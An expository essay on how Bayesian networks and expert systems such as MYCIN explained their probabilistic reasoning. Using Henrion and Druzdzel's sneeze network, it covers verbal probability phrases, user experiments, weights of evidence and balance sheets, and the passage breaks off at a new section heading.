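# What explaining Bayesian networks teaches about reporting an AI model's beliefs

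## What is a Bayesian network, and why did its answers need explaining?

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows join variables, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of states of its parents (the variables whose arrows point at it). Physicians and engineers use these networks to estimate the probability of something they cannot observe, such as a disease or a fault, from something they can, such as a symptom or an instrument reading. A probability alone gives users very little to check or argue with, so since the 1980s researchers have written programs that explain how a network reached its result. Their methods and their experiments on users are now relevant to the newer problem of reporting what a large neural network represents about the world when nobody has named its variables and the person asking cannot check the answer.

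### The sneeze network

Harry is in the house of a new acquaintance when he starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. He then sees small paw marks on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking in the next room. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) asked people to think aloud as they judged how likely the cold was at each point. They also built a network for the problem, with seven true-or-false variables.

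| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | none | 0.08 |
| Cat | none | 0.1 |
| Dog | none | 0.1 |
| Allergy | cat | 0.8 with a cat, otherwise 0 |
| Sneezing | cold, allergy | 0.9 with either alone, 0.99 with both, 0 with neither |
| Paw marks | cat, dog | 0.55 with either alone, 0.775 with both, 0.1 with neither |
| Barking | dog | 0.5 with a dog, otherwise 0 |

The entries for sneezing and paw marks come from what Henrion and Druzdzel call causal strengths. A causal strength is the chance that a cause, if present, is enough to produce the effect. Cold and allergy each have a strength of 0.9 for sneezing, which has no other cause. Cat and dog each have a strength of 0.5 for paw marks, and unnamed other causes have a 0.1 chance of producing them. The effect is absent only if every cause present fails, and each cause works or fails independently of the rest.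 This arrangement is called noisy-OR. With a cat and no dog, the chance of paw marks is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55.

Missing arrows also encode assumptions. The graph has no arrow from cat to sneezing because a cat is assumed to affect sneezing only through the allergy. Once Harry knows whether he is having an allergy attack, learning about the cat doesn't change the probability that he will sneeze, so cat and sneezing are conditionally independent given allergy. Assumptions like this reduce how many numbers the network needs. Seven true-or-false variables have 128 joint states, and a complete table of their probabilities needs 127 separate numbers. The network's tables need 15, and using the causal strengths reduces that to ten, not counting the zeros. The probability of any joint state is the product of the matching entries in the seven tables.

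A finding is an observed value of a variable, here the sneezing, the paw marks or the barking, and the findings together are the evidence. The target is the variable whose probability the user wants explained, here the cold. Its prior is its probability before accounting for the findings, here 0.08, and its posterior is its probability after accounting for them.

Before any evidence, Harry is as likely to have the allergy as the cold, at 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that he has a cold and sneezes is 0.08 × (0.08 × 0.99 + 0.92 × 0.9), about 0.0726. The probability that he has no cold and sneezes from an allergy is 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.9, about 0.0662. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he has a cold, given only the sneezing, is 0.0726 / (0.0726 + 0.0662), about 0.52. The same procedure yields the rest of the sequence.

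| Findings so far | Cold | Allergy | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing, paw marks | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

(Henrion and Druzdzel print 0.44 for the last value of the cold, it seems because their program added up parts that it had already rounded.)

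The paw marks halve the belief in a cold, even though they have no direct connection with colds. They make a cat more likely, which makes an allergy more likely, and an allergy would explain the sneezing, Harry's only reason to suspect a cold. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this "explaining away", where evidence for one cause of an observed effect lowers belief in another cause. The barking then explains away the cat. A dog would account for the paw marks, so belief in a cat falls and belief in a cold regains most of what it lost. It doesn't recover fully because the furniture is still more likely to have paw marks in a house with both animals (0.775) than in a house with only a dog (0.55).

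Explaining away depends on what else one has observed. Without the sneezing, the paw marks would not move the belief in a cold at all. Nor would the barking, if Harry heard it before he had noticed any paw marks. It also depends on how the causes combine. Henrion and Druzdzel proved that, for two independent causes of an observed effect, evidence for one lowers belief in the other exactly when

P(effect | both causes) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only).

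For sneezing, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the condition holds. It fails for causes that must act together to produce the effect. For example, smoke may come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. After we see smoke, evidence of one can raise our belief in the other.

Most of the people who thought aloud about Harry easily worked out which way each piece of evidence should move their belief. They judged a cold about as likely as not after the sneezing, less likely after the paw marks and more likely again after the barking, using almost no numbers. On a problem this small, the network's answers move in the same directions as common sense and add the amounts, but most real networks are larger.

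### Programs that could answer "why"

Users of expert systems (programs meant to perform like a human specialist) first got used to explanations from MYCIN, which used "if … then" rules rather than a Bayesian network. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to help diagnose bacterial infections. Medical experts supplied the rules, and each rule had a certainty factor, a number for the strength of its conclusion.

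*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how a physician could question MYCIN. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the higher goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW and the number of a clause shows the basis for that clause. For the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

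These explanations took little extra work to produce. The programmers had built the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, and MYCIN recorded every goal and the rules it had tried. To explain a step, it looked up the record and printed the rule in English.

Physicians said they wanted explanations from computer consultants. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible requirements for such a program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean rating of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

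Later writers have sometimes overstated this result. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) cites it as an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice they do not understand. It was a questionnaire, and nobody in it received any advice. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were those who replied out of 149 on the Stanford faculty or affiliated with it. They reported what they wanted from such programs. Their wishes seem to have been firm, since those who answered again after the course demanded more overall and kept their demands in the same order. The survey did not test whether explanations would improve their decisions.

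### The price of certainty factors

MYCIN's rules were easy to print, but the numbers attached to them, called certainty factors, were unsound. A certainty factor runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, not how strong the belief is afterwards. For favourable evidence, it equals the share of doubt that the evidence removes, (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior). MYCIN also used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, and *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) gives a case where that goes wrong. A hypothesis that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 gets a certainty factor of 0.5, and one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 gets 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher.

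Explaining away caused worse trouble. A rule applies regardless of what else is true or how the program came to believe its premise. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. A rule that leads from alarm to burglary raises belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm rises, even if it rises because of news of an earthquake. One can add a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries, but that rule would also apply when no alarm had sounded. Likewise, in Harry's case, a rule that paw marks count against a cold is wrong when he is not sneezing, and too strong once he has heard the dog. To get every case right, whoever writes the rules has to write one for each combination of observations.

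Heckerman also shows that certainty factors overcount evidence from a common source. If radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl all came from one informant, they should be less persuasive than reports from three separate informants, but the scheme treats them as separate evidence. His earlier *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) interpreted certainty factors in terms of probability. Under that interpretation, each formula for combining them implicitly makes an independence assumption that most real problems violate. MYCIN still performed well, which Adams thought was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

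Elsaesser (1989) points out in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* that a printed MYCIN rule includes the rule's own certainty but not how the certainty of the hypothesis changed when the rule fired. A physician could therefore follow the logic without knowing how MYCIN arrived at the final certainty.

### "No easy way to interpret these actions"

Diagnostic programs based on probability were older than MYCIN. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that one program for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, while expert physicians averaged 65 to 80 percent. Enthusiasm for such programs still faded in the early 1970s. The paper attributes this partly to poor user interfaces and partly to the crude assumptions that a patient had only one disease and that findings were independent of each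 other given that disease. Critics also complained that formal calculation was too unlike human reasoning for users to understand and trust the results.

According to Elsaesser, AI researchers generally shared this last complaint by 1982. Elsaesser quotes a passage from that year by Barr and Feigenbaum about a program that used Bayes' rule. They wrote that the program's actions did not model how physicians reason, and that "there is no easy way to interpret these actions" for people who do not know the program.

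During the 1980s, Bayesian networks did away with the crude assumptions by allowing a patient to have two diseases and findings to depend on one another. The developers of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, tried rules, certainty factors and other substitutes for probability before returning to it. Henrion and colleagues report that the developers' expert noticed the improvement at once, without knowing which method was in use. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a later Pathfinder that covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features with over 14,000 probabilities. No pathologist could check a model of that size by thinking it through, as one can with Harry's cold.

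Lacave and Díez argue that Bayesian networks need explanation more than rule-based systems did, and are harder to explain. A rule-based system is supposed to imitate an expert, so its steps should look familiar. A Bayesian network is normative. It computes what someone ought to believe given the model and the evidence, whether or not anyone reasons that way. Henrion and Druzdzel doubted that rule-based systems were closer to human reasoning. They found surprisingly little experimental evidence that certainty factors, which some of those systems used, describe human reasoning any better than probability does. They also saw no merit in a program that reproduced people's known errors, and asked whether we are forced to choose between unreliable systems and inexplicable ones.

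Explanation is also harder for a normative program. Henrion and colleagues compare two systems that advised on diseased apple trees. The builders of the rule-based system tuned it until it agreed with the expert. The other, a network extended with costs and decisions, implied that fungicide was barely worth using in a case where the expert's intuition favoured it. When the analyst and the expert reviewed the discrepancy, the expert changed his mind, because the result followed from opinions he held more firmly than that intuition. If he hadn't seen the intermediate steps, he would have had only the program's conclusion to weigh against his intuition.

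### What an explanation can be about

Lacave and Díez sort explanations first by focus. An explanation of the evidence identifies the values of the unobserved variables that best account for the findings, usually to reach a diagnosis. An explanation of the model describes what the graph and tables contain, for instance that a cat usually brings on Harry's allergy, and requires no findings. An explanation of the reasoning justifies a result by showing why the belief in a cold fell from 0.52 to 0.27, why it did not fall further, or what it would be if the dog had not barked.

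It is easy to confuse the best explanation of the evidence with the probability of a single cause. In the sneeze network, when the only evidence is the sneezing, the most probable combination of cold, cat and allergy is a cat, an allergy and no cold, with a probability of 0.48. A cold with no cat and no allergy is just behind, at 0.47. But the posterior probability of a cold is 0.52, because it also includes the cases where Harry has a cold and the house has a cat. Someone who heard only the best explanation would conclude that Harry probably has no cold, which contradicts the network's posterior.

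Explanations also differ in purpose and level. A description shows what the network contains, such as the intermediate values for cat and allergy in the table above. An explanation aimed at comprehension is meant to show how the findings affect the conclusion, individually and together. A micro-level explanation accounts for the change in one variable by the changes in its neighbours. For example, the allergy became more likely because the cat did. A macro-level explanation follows a whole route through the network, from the barking through the dog, the paw marks, the cat, the allergy and the sneezing to the cold.

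*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds the explanation of decisions, which concerns whether the user knows enough to act and, if not, what else to find out. With the probability of a cold at 0.45, Harry can hardly say whether he has one. Looking for a cat would nearly settle the question, because the probability would drop to about 0.11 if he found one and rise to 1 if he could be sure there was none.

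## Can words convey a probability and a change in belief?

The probability that Harry has a cold rises from 0.08 to 0.52 when he sneezes, falls to 0.27 when he sees the paw marks, and rises to 0.45 when he hears the dog. Early explanation programs put such numbers into English because their designers expected people to reason better with words. Elsaesser cites 1980s experiments by Alf Zimmer in which people came much closer to Bayes' theorem when they could express probabilities in words. A program that puts probabilities into words needs two vocabularies, one for how probable something is and one for how much a finding has changed that probability.

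### Phrases and templates

Elsaesser's program used eleven phrases for probabilities.

| Phrase | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.91–0.99 |
| Highly probable | 0.82–0.90 |
| Quite likely | 0.73–0.81 |
| Rather likely | 0.64–0.72 |
| Better than even | 0.55–0.63 |
| Fair chance | 0.46–0.54 |
| Not quite even chance | 0.37–0.45 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 0.28–0.36 |
| Rather unlikely | 0.19–0.27 |
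| Improbable | 0.09–0.18 |
| Highly improbable | 0.01–0.08 |

The number eleven comes from an assumption about memory. If people can keep about five symbols in mind, and naturally split the scale at an even chance, they can tell apart five phrases on each side and one in the middle. On this scale, the probability that Harry has a cold starts as "highly improbable", rises to a "fair chance", drops to "rather unlikely" and ends at "not quite even chance".

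Elsaesser saw no natural midpoint for changes in probability, so he allowed five phrases in each direction: "a bit", "somewhat", "quite a bit", "much" or "a great deal" more or less likely. The prototype chose among them using posterior / (posterior + prior), which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so any doubling gives 2/3. Lacave and Díez list two of the cut-offs. An event is "a great deal more likely" if its probability has grown at least fivefold, and "much more likely" if it has grown between 2.5 and five times.

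The phrases go into sentence templates modelled on what the mathematician George Polya called shaded inductive patterns. In one pattern, A implies B, B was already almost certain, and B turns out to be true, so A becomes very little more credible. In another, A implies B, B was hardly credible without A, and B turns out to be true, so A becomes very much more credible. Both patterns agree with Bayes' theorem. If A guarantees B, observing B changes the probability of A from P(A) to P(A) / P(B). If P(A) is 0.4, the probability of A rises to about 0.42 when P(B) is 0.95, and to 0.8 when P(B) is 0.5.

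Elsaesser built the prototype for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to judge whether new chemicals cause cancer. In one sample explanation, the program first describes the probability that chemical P345-22 is a carcinogen, based on its structure alone, as "not quite an even chance". It adds that a positive result on a certain test is "quite likely" for chemicals of this class, which makes the hypothesis "somewhat more likely" and brings it to "highly probable".

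The phrases in this explanation are inconsistent if taken literally, even though it reads smoothly. If a positive result had a probability of at least 0.73 for any chemical in the class, the posterior could not exceed 0.45 / 0.73, or about 0.62, well short of "highly probable". The ranges are consistent only if "quite likely" refers to the chemicals in the class that do cause cancer, and the harmless ones test positive between about 5 and 15 percent of the time. The result is so informative because this false-positive rate is low, which the explanation doesn't mention.

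### QIQ's sentences

Henrion and Druzdzel wrote a program called QIQ (for "Qualitative Interface to the Quantitative") that describes a whole network in words. It uses adjectives for the probability of an event and adverbs of frequency for the strength of a cause, and prints the number next to each. For the sneeze network, it writes "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)" and "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy".

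The noisy-OR arrangement takes more words, because readers need to know that the causes work independently and whether other causes exist. After stating that a cold and an allergy each "very commonly (p=0.9)" cause sneezing, QIQ adds: "Cold does not affect the tendency of allergy to cause sneezing, and vice versa." It then states that sneezing has no other cause, whereas for the paw marks it mentions "other very unlikely (p=0.1) causes". About fourteen such sentences contain all ten numbers the network needs. They are accurate but tedious, and describing a network with hundreds of variables this way would fill a book.

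The wording isn't fully consistent, even in an example this small. A probability of 0.1 is called "very unlikely" for the other causes of paw marks but "unlikely" for the cat. Henrion and Druzdzel allowed different mappings from numbers to phrases within one network, since "unlikely" may mean one probability for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. Users could also choose a mapping from the research literature or supply their own.

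Different scales can give quite different impressions of the same number. Before the paw marks and the barking, QIQ printed that the cold was "slightly more likely than not (p=0.52)". After the barking, the probability has fallen by 0.08, and QIQ prints that the cold is "fairly unlikely (p=0.44)". On Elsaesser's scale, 0.44 is "not quite even chance". A reader who sees only QIQ's phrases would think that Harry had good news, while a reader of Elsaesser's would think that little had changed.

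### The MITRE experiment

Elsaesser tested his templates on problems that people usually get wrong. Suppose a drug test detects 90 percent of users, and an employee tests positive. Many people put the probability that this employee uses drugs at 0.9. They neglect the base rate, the share of all employees who use drugs. If 5 percent of employees use drugs and the test wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, the correct probability is about 0.32.

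He took seven problems of this kind from the psychological literature, altering some of them, and sent them to randomly selected technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Two groups of about 50 people returned them. For each problem, they chose which of five intervals between 0 and 1 contained the answer. One group read the original text. The other read the same text with an explanation from the program just before the question, and nothing drew their attention to it. Most people in the first group neglected the base rate. In the second group, the answers shifted noticeably towards the correct interval.

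I would not be the case that these readers had necessarily understood the inference.

The program's explanations end by stating the posterior in words, so someone who reads that drug use is "somewhat unlikely" can pick the right interval without following the reasoning. Elsaesser had no third group that saw only the answer in words, so we can't tell how much the rest of the explanation added. He also didn't test whether people who had read the explanations did better on a new problem without one. All the problems were of the simplest kind, with one hypothesis and one finding, whereas the barking is linked to Harry's cold through five other variables and takes a chain of sentences to explain.

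Elsaesser wrote that the experiment addressed the central issues only indirectly. He had also interviewed toxicologists at the Environmental Protection Agency, after a consultant warned him that the agency's decision makers would "never use" a Bayesian system. The toxicologists seemed to find the explanations understandable and acceptable, though he considered such testimony the weakest kind of evidence.

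### Difference or ratio?

The prototype used ratios to choose its phrases for changes in probability. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (1990) tested whether people do the same. They gave 19 MITRE staff a total of 747 pairs of probabilities for abstract events, all between 1 and 99 percent. In a typical question, new information changed the probability of Event A from 5 percent to 1 percent. Participants chose one of four phrases to describe a decrease, from "a little" to "a great deal" less likely, or one of four matching phrases for an increase.

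Elsaesser and Henrion considered whether a phrase stands for a fixed ratio between the prior and posterior probabilities, a fixed difference between them, or a fixed ratio between their odds (the odds of an event are p / (1 − p)). They plotted prior against posterior and drew the line that best separated each phrase from its neighbour. If people go by differences, the lines should all have a slope of 1. Five of the six had slopes between 0.94 and 1.05, and together the lines matched 72 percent of the participants' choices.

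For increases from a low starting point, "a little more likely" means a rise of up to about 9 percentage points, "somewhat" up to about 18, "quite a bit" up to about 32, and "a great deal" anything larger. By these thresholds, the sneezing makes Harry's cold a great deal more likely, the paw marks make it quite a bit less likely, and the barking makes it somewhat more likely. The prototype used "somewhat more likely" for the chemical P345-22, whose probability rose by at least 37 points, but these participants would mostly have called that rise "a great deal more likely".

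The sixth line, between "quite a bit less likely" and "a great deal less likely", had a slope of only 0.55. An event that starts at 90 percent has to drop about 50 points, to below about 40 percent, to count as a great deal less likely, while one that starts at 20 percent has to drop about 19 points, to about 1 percent. For large decreases, people seem to consider the share of the original probability that is left as well as the size of the drop.

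Before this study, Elsaesser had used two examples to show why the choice of rule matters. In one, a probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and in the other, it rises from 0.91 to 0.95.

| Change | Difference | Ratio | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.9 |

He thought one might call the first "a great deal more likely" and the second "slightly more likely". Both are "a little more likely" according to the lines from the later study.

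That is a poor description if the event is a disaster. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of a dam failure from 0.001 to 0.05. On the difference scale, the failure is now only "a little more likely", but the expected number of deaths is fifty times as high, and precautions that were too expensive before may now be worth the money. Elsaesser's eleven phrases don't help either, since 0.001 and 0.05 are both "highly improbable". He did note that equal steps suit only fields where probabilities spread over the whole range.

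The study is also weakest for these cases. Elsaesser and Henrion drew their pairs at random from the whole range, so only about six of the 747 would have had both probabilities below 10 percent. They excluded anything under 1 percent and warned that people may use the phrases differently there. The events were abstract, so nothing was at stake. The finding is good evidence about how people describe ordinary changes, but it doesn't justify calling a fiftyfold increase in a serious risk a small increase. A program should print both probabilities for such a risk, and probably the ratio too.

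### One phrase, many readings

A phrase also has to mean roughly the same thing to the reader as to the programmer. Elsaesser adapted his eleven phrases from work by Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), who had 188 people assign numbers to 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but opposites were not symmetrical. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, rather than the 0.21 that symmetry would give. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes pooled figures from several such studies, which show the same pattern, with "probable" at 0.68 and "not probable" at 0.18. It also compares people with language models and finds that the two use these phrases differently.

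Averages hide how much individuals disagree. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 19 professional avalanche forecasters assigned numbers to the terms they work with. Their answers ranged from 8 to 64 in 100 for "likely" and from 28 to 90 in 100 for "very likely". The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) concludes that people differ substantially from one another but that each person is fairly consistent from one occasion to the next, although some studies dispute this consistency.

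In a much larger online quiz, more than 5,000 volunteers put numbers on 19 phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", as Kucharski (2026) reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. In official British usage, the phrase means a probability of 40 to 50 percent, so it would correctly describe the 0.44 probability of Harry's cold after the barking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would call the same probability "about as likely as not", its phrase for anything from 33 to 66 percent.

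What a word conveys also depends on the setting. QIQ uses "commonly" for a causal strength of 0.8, but on European medicine leaflets, "common" describes side effects far rarer than that. According to the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), patients taking statins who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34 percent on average, compared with 8 percent when the leaflet gave the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18 percent and 2 percent.

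Two phrases that suggest the same probability can lead readers to think about different things. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) asked 481 people in the UK about climate forecasts. Some read that an outcome was "unlikely" and others that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups took this to mean a probability of around 20 percent. Asked to pick a reason to complete the statement, 97 percent of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the outcome would not happen, compared with 20 percent of the other group. Almost half of the "unlikely" group also thought that the scientist giving the forecast was disagreeing with colleagues, about twice the share in the other group. QIQ's phrase "fairly unlikely" may therefore direct readers to reasons for doubting that Harry has a cold, although the probability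 is close to 50 percent.

### Printing the number beside the phrase

QIQ printed numbers with its phrases. Henrion and Druzdzel thought that some users would want the numbers, and that others might gradually learn from them what the phrases meant. Later experiments on climate and intelligence reports give a stronger reason to include numbers. The IPCC defines its phrases in a table, but readers who see only the phrases often misunderstand them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research. It reports that people underestimate the probability when a phrase stands for a high one and overestimate it when the phrase stands for a low one, and that giving them the table helps only slightly.

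Readers interpret probability phrases more accurately when the numbers are in the same sentence. Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Half saw the IPCC's phrases alone, and the other half, who also saw the numerical range in brackets, came closer to the intended meanings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) cite figures for how often readers agreed with the IPCC's meanings: 27 percent when the numbers were in a linked table and 40 percent, which is still low, when they were in brackets. In their own experiment, *Verbal probabilities*, they tested four formats for the US intelligence agencies' phrases on 924 people, and brackets again helped.

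Another option is a better scale of probability phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based each phrase's numerical range on how people use it. Their scale conveyed the intended meaning better than the IPCC's. It would still need to be recalibrated for each field, because patients and programmers understand "common" so differently.

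The numbers in these experiments were mostly ranges, because the IPCC and the intelligence agencies define their phrases that way. A Bayesian network computes a single value, and printing that value may convey the probability even better than a range does. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Tran and colleagues asked people to calculate with probabilities. People gave more accurate and coherent answers with single numbers than with words, but ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 had no advantage over words. This seems to conflict with Zimmer's finding that people reason better in words, though the tasks were different. Words may be precise enough for judging whether a probability should rise or fall, but too vague for calculating its new value.

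Developers of Bayesian networks have mostly ignored this research. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020) found that most verbal explanations still came from filling in templates, and that developers commonly printed bare numbers. They thought this made the explanations less acceptable to users. Evidence from medicine leaflets suggests the opposite, at least for simple risks. In one experiment with 187 people, absolute frequencies (the number of patients affected out of a hundred, for example) increased satisfaction compared with words and made estimates more accurate for two of the four side effects.

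Words can also mislead when an explanation lists several pieces of evidence. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear two forecasts of 60 percent tend to settle near 60 percent, but people who hear "likely" twice tend to conclude "very likely". Someone who reads that the sneezing makes a cold likely, and that a cough does too, might combine the phrases in the same way. Whether that is right depends on how much each finding contributes and whether the findings overlap, which the phrases don't convey.

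## Which findings moved the belief, and by how much?

Between the first sneeze and the barking, the probability that Harry has a cold rises from 0.08 to 0.45. To explain the rise, a program can divide it among the three findings. Each finding's share, called its contribution, shows whether the finding counted for or against a cold, and how strongly. Researchers have measured contributions in several ways, and the results for the barking range from zero to 18 percentage points.

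### Weight of evidence

One measure compares how probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The weight of evidence that a finding e provides for a hypothesis H is

W(H:e) = log [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)].

The weight is positive if the finding favours H, negative if it counts against H, and zero if the finding is equally likely whether or not H is true. Alan Turing used this measure in the Second World War to break the German navy's Enigma messages, as his colleague I. J. Good (2003) recounts in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*. Turing's unit, for logarithms to base 10, was the ban, named after Banbury, the town that supplied the stationery. Good thought that the smallest weight a person could notice was roughly a tenth of a ban, which raises a probability of 50 percent to about 56 percent.

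Weights add up, provided that each one takes the earlier findings into account:

W(H : e₁ and e₂) = W(H : e₁) + W(H : e₂ | e₁).

For Harry's cold, the weights are as follows.

| Finding | Probability with a cold | Probability without a cold | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.907 | 0.072 | 12.6 | +1.10 |
| Paw marks, given the sneezing | 0.191 | 0.573 | 0.33 | −0.48 |
| Barking, given both | 0.150 | 0.068 | 2.22 | +0.35 |
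| All three together | 0.0260 | 0.0028 | 9.33 | +0.97 |

Adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the updated odds, which can then be converted to a probability. Harry's prior odds are 0.08 / 0.92, whose logarithm is −1.06. Adding 0.97 gives −0.09, which corresponds to odds of 0.81 and a probability of 0.45.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues that the formula follows from what we should require of a weight. The weight should depend only on how probable the finding is if H is true and if H is false, and together with the prior it should determine the posterior. Only a function of the ratio P(e | H) / P(e | not H) meets both conditions. If weights should also add up, like the weights in one pan of a scale, the function has to be a logarithm.

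He also explains why he rejects the more obvious measure, the difference between the posterior and the prior. Rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1 are both 0.25, but the second makes a probable claim certain. Their weights are 0.48 and infinity. A probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 0.25.

The weight of the sneezing also stays the same however common colds are. If the prior were 0.001, a weight of 1.10 would raise the probability to only about 0.012, a gain of one percentage point, compared with 44 points for Harry's cold. A user may want both the weight, which describes the strength of the evidence, and the difference in points, which describes the effect on belief. Elsaesser and Henrion's participants mostly chose their phrases by the difference, so a program that prints only weights will not match the way most people talk about changes in probability.

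### Balance sheets

In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed laying out the weights as a balance sheet. Their system for patients with dyspepsia (indigestion) in Glasgow listed the findings for a peptic ulcer on one side and the findings against it on the other, with weights in hundredths of a ban, as Šutovský (2013) describes in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*. A balance sheet for Harry's cold would look like this:

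| | For a cold | Against a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | 106 |
| Sneezing | 110 | |
| Paw marks | | 48 |
| Barking | 35 | |
| Total | 145 | 154 |

The total against the cold is larger by 9, so a cold is slightly less likely than not. The layout lets a user see at once that the evidence conflicts, and a physician who disagrees with the result can look for the entry responsible. This layout is easiest to justify when the findings are independent given the diagnosis, because each finding then has a single weight, whatever else the patient reports. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones could assume this independence for simple networks.

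Pathfinder, the program for lymph-node diseases, used weights to compare two diseases, or two groups of diseases, that the user chose. Before examining a feature, the user could see how each possible value would affect the comparison, drawn as a bar with a length proportional to the weight. If Harry had sneezed but not yet looked at the furniture, a similar display would show −0.48 for finding paw marks and +0.28 for finding none.

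A finding's weight depends on which alternative the hypothesis is compared with. Sneezing has a weight of 1.10 for a cold against no cold. If Harry instead compares a cold without an allergy to an allergy without a cold, sneezing has a weight of zero, because either one makes him sneeze with probability 0.9. The paw marks then have a weight of −0.57. Both sets of weights are correct, so a display has to show which comparison it uses.

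*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) extends the balance sheet to networks where findings may depend on one another. Its method calculates the weight of each finding given the findings the user has already entered, as in the table for Harry, so the weights add up to the correct total. But as Lacave and Díez point out, the importance of each finding then depends on the order in which the user enters the findings.

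### One finding, several contributions

The barking changes the belief in a cold only if Harry has already sneezed and seen the paw marks, and then it adds 18 percentage points. Harry could have made his three observations in six orders, and the belief ends at 0.45 in all of them. The table gives the change at each step in percentage points.

| Order | Sneezing | Paw marks | Barking |
|---|---|---|---|
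| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | +44.3 | −25.5 | +18.1 |
| Sneezing, barking, paw marks | +44.3 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Paw marks, sneezing, barking | +18.7 | 0 | +18.1 |
| Paw marks, barking, sneezing | +36.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Barking, sneezing, paw marks | +44.3 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Barking, paw marks, sneezing | +36.8 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, each row adds up to 36.8 points, the whole change from the prior to the posterior. The rows differ only in how much of that change they assign to each finding. The weights of evidence vary in the same way, so the percentage scale is not the cause. The barking has a weight of 0.35 when it comes last, as in the first row, and zero when it comes before the paw marks.

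Crediting findings in the order they were entered works well for a user who has just entered a result and wants to know why the probability moved, because it describes a change the user saw on the screen. It works badly for a summary of a finished case, because two physicians with the same patient and the same test results could get different balance sheets if one of them entered the blood test first. In Harry's case, one sheet would count the dog as substantial evidence for a cold and another would give it zero weight.

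Good recommends that people who weigh evidence, such as jurors, imagine it arriving in another order and check that they reach the same odds. A program could offer the same exercise by letting users rearrange the findings. They would at least see that a finding's entry can change with the order, although nine findings can be arranged in 362,880 ways.

Measuring each finding alone against the prior avoids the problem of order. BANTER, a 1994 program for training physicians, did this. For Harry, it would give the sneezing 44.3 points and the other two findings none. A user would learn that the sneezing suggests a cold, but not why the network gives 0.45 rather than 0.52. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, criticise this simplification because it neglects the rest of the evidence.

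### Leaving a finding out

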